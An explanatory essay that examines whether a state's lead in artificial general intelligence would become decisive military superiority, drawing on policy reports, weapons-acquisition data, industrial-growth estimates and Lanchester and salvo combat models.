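# Whether an AGI Lead Would Convert into Decisive Military Superiority

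## The claim and what would have to be true

Many people in the United States who build AI or make policy about it describe a race with China, partly for military reasons. They argue that if AI comes to do most intellectual work better than people can, the first state to have it could invent weapons, build them and direct them in battle so much faster than its rivals that no other armed force could stand up to it. Philosophers and AI researchers had discussed the idea for a decade before it reached Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build such AI first. President Trump has since said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

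The premise is less remote than it used to be. In 2022 AI models could hardly produce a coherent line of code. By June 2026 they were writing most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put AI's share of the programming for Anthropic's products, which include the company's own AI, at 90 percent in January. AI that helps to build its successors could speed up its own improvement, and Rendall and colleagues think an early stage of this loop has arguably begun. None of this is evidence about war, though, because programming needs no factories and no enemy is trying to stop it.

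### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work, though definitions vary. RAND (2025), an American research institute, counts only economically useful work. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines AGI in the center's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) as AI with human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Rendall and colleagues require it to match the most competent people on most tasks, so a state could meet Stokes's definition well before it met theirs. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. An AGI lead is how long one state has AGI before its rival does.

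The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant that an actor has technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz of Convergence Analysis. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on the period, since technology that would have let someone conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination also requires more than the power to destroy. The United States and Russia can destroy each other today, but neither dominates the other.

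Second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of one's own, keeps them in that position. An article in Lawfare attributes the Cold War peace between the superpowers to this capability, since whichever attacked could expect the other to destroy it in return. To escape that threat, an attacker would need a disarming first strike, which destroys or disables the rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. No nuclear power has been able to count on that for decades, but Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could change this.

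### Three outcomes

People who say that AI will bring "military superiority" may mean any of three things.

The most modest version of the claim is that an AGI lead gives a useful military edge. The leader plans faster, finds targets sooner or builds cheaper drones, so it wins more often or with smaller losses. Its rival can still fight and sometimes win.

Conventional dominance is a much greater advantage. The leader can win any non-nuclear war, but rivals' nuclear arsenals still deter attacks on their core interests. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this "subnuclear dominance". For example, the leader could sink a rival's fleet in a war over an island but could not safely march on the rival's capital.

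They call the last outcome "strategic monopoly," meaning a monopoly of power that overrides nuclear deterrence as well. Only this outcome matches Bostrom's definition, and evidence for a lesser one does not establish it. For example, a drone force that could defeat every army in the world would prove conventional dominance, but a rival could still launch nuclear missiles from its submarines.

### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

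Bostrom's version concerned any project, state or private, that reached superintelligence first, and it depended heavily on speed. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group session on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a very fast jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. Most later disagreement stems from that condition.

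Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest statement of the claim in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." He expects billions of automated scientists to do decades of military research in a short time, and he thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technology was against Iraq in 1991. If AI improves very abruptly, he thinks a lead of months could plausibly be enough. He also thinks the leader could likely destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively, which would give it a strategic monopoly. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress.

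Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) made a milder proposal, that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority", even if only for a time, and offer other countries a share in AI's benefits in return for their support. Conventional dominance, or perhaps less, would be enough for that plan. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) went further and compared a conflict between a state with powerful AI and states without it to "a war between humans and mice". Amodei was "not totally sure" that nuclear deterrence would hold. He allowed that the methods of defeating it might prove infeasible, but judged the stakes too high to rely on it. He was arguing from caution, and his claim is much weaker than Aschenbrenner's forecast. He also runs one of the companies competing to build powerful AI, and he uses the argument to support a ban on selling advanced chips to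 China.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that if only one state had superintelligence, it might overpower the others as completely as the Spanish conquerors overpowered the Aztecs. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique of their strategy, objects that they never explain precisely how the balance of power would shift. Military writers have also taken up the theme. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to surpass human ability within about a decade and predicts an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought.

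### Who doubts it

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that AGI would bring military advantages. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he argues that these advantages are easy to overstate and that being first would be worth less than people assume. He examines superior intelligence and superior speed separately.

Weisiger bases his argument about intelligence on game theory. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable by using mixed strategies, which means varying their choices so that no single reply always beats them. Even a perfect mind would lose to such an opponent some of the time. Germany's plan for conquering France in 1940 depended on the French and British misreading where the main attack would come. If they had seen it sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. An AGI might have found the same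 plan or a better one, but it would still have been a gamble. Weisiger also expects that fast machines would need constant replacement under heavy fire, so the rate of resupply would limit the advantage of speed.

The game-theory point is weaker than it looks against the strongest version of the claim. A mixed strategy guarantees a player the best average result the game allows, but if the other side's weapons are good enough, that result may still be defeat. Cavalry would lose to tanks even if its movements were unpredictable. Weisiger's case is most persuasive for AI that makes better decisions with roughly the equipment both sides already have.

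Stokes, who approaches the question through economics and statecraft, writes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because the state that has it must still apply it. The AI has to perform particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and he thinks the conversion could prove unworkable in some cases. He names five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China, only one of them military: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI itself, and political effects at home and abroad. Loss of control could leave the leader weaker than before. He calls his method "informed speculation", so the report offers a framework rather than a measurement. He still considers a lead important enough to advise Washington to prepare to steal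 or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first.

Part of this dispute arises because Weisiger and Stokes write about AGI, while Aschenbrenner writes about superintelligence. One could consistently believe that AGI would give an edge and superintelligence would give a monopoly. But there is less evidence for claims about more capable systems. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may resemble gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

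### What would have to be true

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman set out two conditions for a decisive military advantage in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). Superintelligence would have to produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability and undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones.

Katzke and Futerman require a leap in capability because advantage is relative. If capability rose gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep rough parity. They would also have time to interfere, by coercion or attack, before the advantage arrived. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their strategy on such interference, expecting states to sabotage any rival project that threatens to pull ahead. The nuclear condition is required almost by definition, because an advantage is not decisive if a rival can still deter the leader. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions,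 without arguing that either will hold, to show that a race would then be extremely dangerous even for the state that expects to win it.

Some people who expect superintelligence soon also don't assume that an AI lead would convert into decisive military superiority. Barnett and Scher (2025) think the world is on course to build superintelligence and fear that it will kill everyone. Yet their research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, lists turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge from keeping the lead. Their open questions include which weapons would be decisive, whether destroying a rival's nuclear and AI arsenals would be enough, and whether other countries could retaliate.

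Written out in full, the claim is a chain of six conditions.

1. The lead lasts long enough. The leader has to stay ahead for as long as all the later steps take. Aschenbrenner himself doubts this one: he thinks security at American laboratories is so poor that China could simply steal what it needs.

2. The AI produces militarily useful advances. Good answers to scientific questions are not enough. Some of them have to become weapons, tactics or cyberattacks that outperform what forces can already buy.

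3. The leader builds and fields these advances in quantity. Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite point out that the most brilliant idea still has to pass through procurement and production. Aschenbrenner's answer is that robots would build the factories too.

4. The rival cannot counter them in time. Weisiger expects every innovation to provoke a counter-innovation, as drones have provoked jamming and nets in Ukraine. Amodei replies that only a state with comparable AI could produce adequate defences, and that an AI lead may feed on itself.

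5. Nuclear retaliation no longer limits the leader. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and his co-author treat this as the condition that counts most, in an interview that Rodriguez summarises: while a rival keeps a secure second strike, even a massive lead does not let a state fully impose its will. The experts in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debate whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance at all.

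6. Victory yields political control. The United States did not fail to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq for want of firepower, as Weisiger notes, and Mateusz adds Vietnam. Amodei's fear is that AI would remove this obstacle as well, with drones and surveillance that could follow every citizen.

A chain like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all six would hold about 26 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, they would all hold about 53 percent of the time. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how much the result depends on the individual estimates. The conditions are also related. An AI capable enough to find hidden submarines would probably also be good at designing factories and defeating countermeasures, so multiplying six cautious guesses, each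 made in isolation, will give too low a probability.

Some proposed routes also skip steps between an AGI lead and military superiority. Aschenbrenner suggests that the earliest superintelligent systems might shut down a rival's forces by hacking, before anyone had mass-produced a new weapon. Amodei suggests that surveillance and propaganda alone could be enough to take over a country, with no clear moment at which a nuclear response would seem appropriate. Neither gives much detail on how this would work against a state that expected it.

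If any one condition fails, the leader does not get the monopoly, but it may still have a large advantage. If only the nuclear condition fails, the leader has conventional dominance. That is valuable because, as Weisiger points out, most countries have no nuclear weapons, and great powers also quarrel over matters beyond their core interests, where nuclear arsenals do not guarantee peace. If rivals can counter the new weapons after a year or two, the leader has a useful edge until then. If only political control fails, the leader can destroy a rival's armed forces but cannot govern the country. Mateusz describes another such case, in which the United States could be sure of winning a war against China and its partners but would suffer sizable losses. It would bargain from strength but still have to compromise.

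## Theoretical arguments about faster weapons research and production

People who expect an AGI lead to turn quickly into military power usually imagine AI taking over AI research first, then the rest of science and engineering, and finally factory work, including in the factories that make robots. If each step goes fast, the leader could field weapons that its rivals had not expected for decades. Sceptics accept much of this for work that computers can do alone, but they doubt that testing and manufacturing would speed up nearly as much.

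### From AI research to weapons research

AI research comes first because it needs little equipment besides computers. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from 80,000 Hours, argues that this step depends on whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the number of chips unchanged, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. If it does, the same chips can run twice as many digital researchers, who produce the next doubling, and growth continues until it meets some other limit.

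If they don't, the process gradually stops, although it may achieve a lot first. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of effort brings only 0.7 of a doubling in quality. An initial doubling then leads to a further 0.7, then 0.49, and so on, adding up to about 3.3 doublings. Research capacity would grow tenfold and then level off. According to 80,000 Hours, estimates from past research suggest that the true figure could be below one but has a good chance of being above it.

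In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner applies the same reasoning to weapons, asking readers to imagine the military advances of the whole twentieth century happening in less than a decade. An army would go from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth aircraft and precision weapons.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, apply the same rate to undersea sensing. They suppose that by 2030 AI makes research in the field ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century, to the level otherwise expected around 2130. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them went on its first patrol, the science of detecting submarines would be fifty years beyond the level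 otherwise expected at the end of that boat's service life.

The example shows how badly a tenfold speed-up would upset plans that run for decades, but the tenfold figure is an assumption. It also describes only scientific progress. A navy would still have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean, and they might not find the submarines. Pruet and colleagues mention superconductors as one possible way to detect them, because superconductors are very sensitive to the magnetic disturbance that a steel hull causes. Versions that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea. By February 2026, AI had shown promise in the search for such materials, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

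Pruet and colleagues quote Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI might slow science down by producing better predictions from incorrect theories, so that scientists keep those theories for longer. This problem matters less for weapons design than for physics, because designers can often work with an incorrect theory as long as its predictions hold. It matters more for weapons that depend on a new scientific idea, as the atomic bomb did.

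In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale expects early superintelligence to reach technologies that people already foresee before it reaches unknown ones, because the foreseen ones are easier. Human researchers might otherwise have developed them in the next 20 to 50 years. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one. If Pimpale is right, the case for faster weapons research does not depend on undiscovered physics. Rivals would also have some idea of what was coming and could start preparing for it.

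### Factories that build factories

Winning a war may take millions of drones, so inventing a better one may not be enough. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore also includes robot factories that multiply rapidly and economic growth of tens of percent a year, which other writers call an "industrial explosion". Today a country that keeps building factories soon runs out of people to work in them, but an economy that could manufacture robot workers would avoid this shortage.

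In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast such an economy could grow. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machines remotely, so AGI would soon lead to capable robots. They would also be cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

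His calculation uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A steelworks, for example, needs machinery, and the makers of machinery need steel. Binder uses John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such a system can grow if it reinvests its output. He finds that with robots in place of workers, physical production could double about every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. The result assumes no new technology, and it changes little if robots and chips cost ten times as much, since they make up a small part of total output. Today's economy grows far more slowly, largely because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes.

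Binder concludes that "a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production." That is correct for an economy that is already automated, but the leader would first have to automate its economy. In his model of the transition, overall production takes several years to double, because the economy starts with few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, so a two-year head start would give the leader about 1.4 times as much electricity as it would otherwise have had.

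The size of the starting economy also matters. If a rival began with twice the leader's industrial capacity and the leader's capacity doubled every year, a one-year lead would only bring the two level. Aschenbrenner himself points out that China built roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. In *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. The industrial argument may therefore favour a country that did not build AGI first.

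Davidson and MacAskill describe an industrial explosion in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then self-reproducing machines take over the work, and finally factories build products with atomic precision. They also discuss a case for production that doubles every week. This case is far more speculative than Binder's estimate, which relies on production methods already in use in 2017.

Binder has robot production reaching tens of millions within a few years of AGI. Production is nowhere near that pace now. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time across all kinds of robots at about three years, and output cannot rise much above that trend until new factories open. Humanoid robots are also limited by the supply of high-precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Supplies would allow about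 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times current output, though Epoch AI expects the limit to rise. Binder could fairly reply that today's trend reflects demand for robots that cannot yet do most jobs, and that investors would invest heavily in robots that could.

His calculation gives good reason to think that materials and energy would not prevent very fast growth, but it is weaker evidence about how long engineers, human or artificial, would need to make robots work reliably in hundreds of different industries. The person who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview with Binder, on the EA Forum similarly complained that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

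### Gradual and abrupt gains

How much a lead is worth also depends on how smoothly AI improves. Pruet and colleagues distinguish two extremes. In the gradual case, AI improves steadily as its developers spend more on it. In the abrupt case, capability jumps at some point, and reaching that point slightly before a rival could be decisive. They also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas and ordinary elsewhere. Their example is the rapid improvement of AI in cybersecurity.

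Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states that are behind to sabotage the leader's AI projects. Those states have little reason to do so if the leader's gains come gradually, and much more if they come abruptly.

Steady progress in AI could have abrupt military effects. Pruet and colleagues give an example from planning, in which a supply route looks attractive but turns into a trap six decisions later. A commander whose AI can look only five decisions ahead will take the route, while one whose AI can look seven ahead will avoid it or set the trap. A modest difference in computing power then decides the outcome. Their argument is theoretical and concerns the use of existing forces. Even if an AI suddenly became much better at designing missiles, someone would still have to build and fly them.

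Pimpale thinks current AI development methods favour the slower case. Today's models need lengthy training, so he expects the climb to strong superintelligence to take months or years at the fastest, with several projects perhaps advancing together, whereas early writers on superintelligence often imagined a program that could rewrite itself in hours. Even months would be much less time than it takes to develop a weapon.

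### The bottleneck argument

Critics of the idea of decisive advantage, as Pimpale summarises them, say that a "wonderweapon" may require physical experiments, large amounts of power and other slow or costly resources as well as intelligence. The figures below, invented for illustration, show why this matters in a ten-year weapons programme where AI first makes design a hundred times faster, and then also halves the time needed for testing and production.

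| Stage | Without AI | Design 100 times faster | Testing and production also halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 years | 11 days | 11 days |
| Testing | 4 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| Production build-up | 3 years | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| Total | 10 years | about 7 years | about 3.5 years |

Making design a hundred times faster makes the whole programme only 1.4 times faster. Speeding up design further would hardly help, because it already takes only 11 days. Halving the time for the other stages as well would make the programme 2.8 times faster than without AI. To reach the tenfold speedup assumed by Aschenbrenner and in the undersea example, testing and production would each have to go about seven times faster.

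The calculation gives the time needed for one weapon, but AI could also increase the number of weapons under development. A state with enough test ranges could begin dozens of programmes at once and receive dozens of new weapons in year seven. The calculation also treats the stages as separate, although a better design should fail fewer tests. Some military improvements require hardly any production. For example, an army can install new targeting software on thousands of drones it already owns.

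### How long American weapons take

Real programmes in the United States take about as long as the invented one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits them for Congress, and its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major programmes. The 43 that had delivered a first usable capability took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, from programme start. Another 17 had not yet delivered and were expected to take 149 months. Delivery here means only that some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. Equipping the rest of the force takes longer.

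Antón (2026), in *Recent Improvements in Acquisition Speed to Initial Operational Capability*, gives a better idea of which stages take the time. He examined 128 programmes that had delivered. Seventeen of them used mature technology, skipped formal development and started at the production decision, but still took an average of 3.5 years. Programmes that began with development took 8.7 years if they started before 2010 and 5.6 years if they started later. The difference suggests that development and testing usually take between two and five years. This estimate is rough because few programmes skipped development, and those that did may have been simpler weapons.

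Antón's figures are lower than GAO's partly because he counts from a later starting point in some programmes. He also leaves out programmes that have not delivered. This makes recent programmes look faster than they are, since a slow one that began in 2018 would still be unfinished and therefore excluded.

Revolutionary weapons, which are the most likely to give a leader decisive superiority, have been the slowest to develop. An Army review cited in *Acquisition Cycle Time* (Tate, 2016) advised planners to allow 8 to 14 years to reach the production decision for weapons as new as stealth aircraft or night vision once were, even if they did everything right. It advised 6 to 11 years for new systems built from proven technologies.

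Physical problems cause some of the delay. The Air Force expects to take 14 years to put new engines on its B-52 bombers, from the project's start to first use. Design tests showed that air flowed unevenly into the engines, and engineers had to redesign the inlet. GAO reports that work standards on the production line for the Army's hypersonic missile were missing, inconsistent or unclear. These problems delayed the second missile battery by at least six months and helped delay a Navy destroyer that was to carry a missile from the same line.

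But many delays involve work that AI does well. The Navy cut a planned class of 20 frigates to two after years of unstable designs. The Air Force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion on a control system, mostly software, for its GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. Of the 48 programmes GAO asked about staffing, 40 reported problems such as staff cuts or trouble hiring.

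Software is the most important of these cases. Hardware used to determine how long most weapons took, but Tate suggests that software may now be the slowest part. The Institute for Defense Analyses (2016), where he works, concluded that in that case the Pentagon could get complex weapons sooner only by asking for less software or finding far more productive ways to write it. AI may well be one of those ways. A programme held up mainly by code could speed up by much more than the 1.4 times in the worked example.

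Tate also cautions that software teams spend part of their time discovering work that nobody knew was needed, and that studies of past projects found complex ones could be shortened only slightly. That limit came partly from the difficulty of coordinating large groups of people, which may not apply to AI agents in the same way. Other problems appear only when the software runs on a real aircraft.

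These averages are not physical minimums. A quarter of the programmes in Antón's data delivered in under five years, and a few in less than one. A government that believed it was in a race for survival could skip budget disputes and accept more risk. It is hard to know how much risk this would involve, but nearly all the partial or complete space probe failures that Tate describes came when NASA tried to develop a probe faster than its complexity seemed to allow.

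### Research gains in 2026

In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues found "very few measurements" of AI's effect on science. They thought the case that AI would speed up science was getting stronger, but saw no sound way to project the gains.

Mathematics needs no physical trials. According to Binder, AI systems had begun by August to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems. Software can check every step of a formally written proof, so an AI system can discard failed ideas and try new ones without waiting for a laboratory. Pruet and colleagues note that AI has generally advanced fastest on problems with a clear right and wrong answer.

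Some military work resembles this. Codebreaking is largely mathematics, and Pruet and colleagues list it among the advances that could upset deterrence. Better methods for detecting faint signals in noise could also come quickly, at least where good recordings exist to test them on. Missile engines are different, because engineers cannot prove mathematically whether a particular engine will survive its first flight.

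Chemistry and materials science depend more on physical experiments. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress the next 250 years of progress in these fields into 25. This is the same tenfold pace, but it is a goal rather than a measurement. AI can propose a new superconductor, but scientists still have to make the material and test it.

Suppose that one in ten of an AI's designs works. That success rate would be very useful in a laboratory that can test many candidates cheaply, but poor for missiles. The Air Force's new hypersonic cruise missile programme has cut its planned flight tests from seven to five, and GAO thinks that one serious failure could prevent it from finishing them on time. If each of the five flights tried a different design with a one in ten chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 41 percent. Missile engineers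 refine one design instead of trying five, so the comparison only shows how much the cost of a test matters. Small drones are closer to laboratory samples because an army can build hundreds of variants, fly them all and keep the best.

AI might also help engineers choose better tests, so that they need fewer. Pruet and colleagues report that people who expect science to accelerate cite evidence that AI is already superior at predicting the results of experiments. If testers could learn as much from half as many tests, that alone might halve the testing time in the worked example.

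But engineers test weapons to show that they are reliable as well as to learn how to improve them. A general who has to rely on a missile wants to see it work many times, however well the engineers chose their first experiments.

### Simulation and robots

People who expect rapid acceleration can reasonably respond to the bottleneck argument that AI would also speed up the physical stages. It could replace many real tests with simulated ones, and robots could build prototypes and run laboratories around the clock.

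American weapons programmes could use much more simulation. GAO found that only four of 48 programmes had begun or planned to test a complete digital prototype in a simulated operating environment, while at least 30 of 41 had tested or planned to test a complete physical prototype. Programme officials told GAO that detailed digital models have high upfront costs and need scarce specialists. AI could ease both problems. GAO has also found that leading commercial companies deliver faster by developing products in repeated cycles, so some of the Pentagon's delay comes from how it chooses to develop weapons.

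However, simulations still depend on physical evidence. Computer models gave officials confidence in the B-52's redesigned engine inlet only after wind-tunnel results had confirmed that the models were accurate. Simulation should therefore work best for improvements to familiar weapons, which have decades of test data. Engineers have much less data for a weapon based on a new principle, and they lack complete data on an enemy's secret defences.

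Robots could help more with delays caused by waiting for parts or equipment. The first flight test of new sensors for the F-22 fighter slipped by two months because a failed part delayed the hardware. More machines and spare parts would shorten such waits, and a state with enough of both could run many tests at the same time. The extra machines and parts would help less with tests of whether a part survives years of use, although engineers can sometimes speed up the wear.

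The leader would also have to build the robots first, which in Binder's model takes several years from the arrival of AGI, even with heavy investment. During those years, most of the leader's gains would have to come from software, better designs and better use of existing factories. A rival two years behind could have its own AGI before the leader's robot industry reached full speed.

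## Combat models of autonomous forces and machine command

Until a state with an AGI lead had robot factories, it would fight mostly with kinds of weapons that its rival could also build, and its advantage would lie in the software directing them. No war has been fought between a state with AGI and one without it, so analysts reason from simplified models of combat, some of them mathematical.

The broadest attempt is *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), by the political scientist Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND. They divide war into four "building block" competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. For each, they consider what limits armed forces today and which of those limits AI would remove. They assume that neither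 side has a monopoly on advanced AI.

Burdette and colleagues advise the US military to use AI for mass, deception, resilient networks and mission command, in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. A state with somewhat weaker AI could follow most of this advice.

### Quantity against quality

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out why numbers had come to matter so much in combat. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) explains that a force twice as large was about twice as strong before machine guns and modern artillery, and four times as strong after them. Under Lanchester's square law, a force's fighting strength equals the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because extra units fire more shots and also give the enemy more targets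 to destroy.

Suppose 100 advanced aircraft fight a swarm of cheap drones, and each aircraft destroys targets 25 times as fast as a drone does. The aircraft have a strength of 25 × 100², or 250,000. Five hundred drones would match them, because 500² is also 250,000.

Now suppose the swarm has 600 drones. If A is the number of aircraft left and D the number of drones left, the aircraft disappear at a rate proportional to D and the drones at a rate proportional to 25A, so D² − 25A² stays constant. It starts at 360,000 − 250,000, or 110,000. When the last aircraft is gone, D² is therefore 110,000, which leaves about 332 drones.

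The aircraft shoot down 268 drones in this battle, nearly three for each aircraft lost. In the opening minutes the ratio is higher, at more than four to one. A commander reading the early reports could easily think the aircraft were winning.

In a similar case described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, Burdette and colleagues set 300 superb autonomous fighters against 950 simpler ones and give the better aircraft a nine-to-one advantage in lethality. The simpler force wins, since 9 × 300² is 810,000 and 950² is 902,500. Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had roughly a nine-to-one advantage over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. Burdette and colleagues think this is probably about the largest advantage anyone can expect over a sophisticated opponent.

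The case for numbers depends heavily on that ceiling. Under the square law, a force can make up for any shortage of numbers if its units are good enough:

| Enemy units for each of one's own | Advantage per unit needed to draw level |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9 times |
| 5 | 25 times |
| 10 | 100 times |
| 20 | 400 times |

One aircraft from 1945 is weak evidence for a limit on quality, and it comes from a war between countries with similar science. The limit might not hold if an AGI lead gave one state weapons decades ahead of its rival's. It is more plausible when both states have advanced AI, the case Burdette and colleagues set out to study.

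They also argue that robots could make it cheaper to win by numbers, which has always been possible but has usually required spending more in total. China's crewed J-20 would cost an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, ScienceBlog reports. If the J-20 were nine times as effective as one robot, three robots would match it for about 64 percent of its price. For the price of one J-20, a state could buy 4.7 robots, so the J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective as one robot to be worth buying. Robots also need no pilot training, and an air force can store them for years, as it does missiles.

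These figures compare an estimated price with the price of an aircraft in service, so they may overstate the robot's price advantage. Burdette and colleagues warn the Pentagon against adding so many refinements to its robots that they are no longer cheap.

### When the square law fails

The square law assumes that every unit can find and shoot at an enemy throughout the battle. If the 600 drones had to come through a narrow gap a few at a time, most of them could not fire. A side's strength would then be the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the number of units, rather than by that number squared. The 100 aircraft would be worth 2,500 drones, and they would destroy all 600 while losing 24 aircraft.

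Differences in range also change the calculation. Davis, a US Army colonel, works out that one operator flying one drone at a time can attack an M1A2 tank six times before the tank gets close enough to shoot back. The quality of the tank's gun makes no difference during those attacks.

Missiles cause a deeper problem for Lanchester's model, which assumes a steady stream of bullets and shells, each doing a little damage. Missiles arrive in salvos, and the defender can shoot some of them down. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, devised separate equations for salvos. He meant to show that navies should put their strength into fewer, more capable ships, but found that a weaker, well-dispersed force could destroy a superior fleet if it fired first and the fleet's defences could not stop enough of the missiles.

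An invented example shows how abruptly the outcome can change. Five small ships each fire eight missiles at three large ships. Each large ship can shoot down ten, so ten of the 40 missiles get through, and if three hits sink a ship, all three large ships are lost. If better software let each large ship shoot down 14, none would get through, so a 40 percent improvement in the defences would save the fleet. In Lanchester's model, making each unit 40 percent more effective has the same effect as adding only about 18 percent more units.

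Salvo models are therefore more favourable to an AI leader than the square law is, because slightly better defences or slightly earlier detection could decide a battle. But a rival could overwhelm the defences again by building just a few more missiles.

Davis argues that drones behave like salvos, and that armies need both the salvo equations and Lanchester's. Troops who gather within reach of the enemy's sensors and drones get killed, so they have to spread out. Once they have suppressed those sensors and drones, they must concentrate quickly to take an objective, and Lanchester's reasoning applies again. Fighter aircraft also rely on missiles, so Lanchester's square law is at best a rough guide to the air battle that Burdette and colleagues describe.

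The law has a mixed record against real battles too. In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted Lanchester's equations to daily losses at Kursk in 1943 and in the Ardennes in 1944–45. None of the basic versions fitted well, and none was consistently better than the others. The equations are useful for showing why numbers can matter more than they seem to, but they are a poor way to forecast who will win.

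### Who can build more

If numbers matter as much as Burdette and colleagues suggest, the side with more factories may gain more from military AI than the side with better AI. Many countries already have the software that lets a drone steer itself to a target, which falls far short of AGI. Once both sides have it, their next need is more drones.

The United States starts from a low level of drone procurement. By Davis's figures, the Pentagon plans to field more than 300,000 drones, while Ukraine, with only the world's 57th-largest economy, can make about four million a year. The American plan amounts to about a month of Ukrainian production. In November 2025, US Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said the Army was acquiring about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million over the next two to three years. He thought China could probably make more than twice as many as Ukraine, or over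 eight million a year.

If the Army reaches its target and buys between 330,000 and 500,000 drones a year, China could still make at least 16 to 24 times as many. Under the square law, each American drone would have to be roughly 250 to 600 times as effective as a Chinese one to make up the difference.

That calculation exaggerates China's advantage because it compares what one American service intends to buy with what all of China's factories might make. Most of those drones would also be too small to cross the Taiwan Strait, and a war there would depend more on aircraft, ships and long-range missiles. Still, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China as mobilizing its whole technological and industrial base for military power. A lead in AI models would do little by itself to close a gap in manufacturing capacity.

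Some analysts think this way of counting measures the wrong thing. The full title of *Defining Autonomy*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, states that software rather than drones will decide the next war. The report focuses mainly on the software that selects targets and directs forces. Can Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute expects the advantage to go to whichever side can process information, command its forces and strike both faster and on a larger scale.

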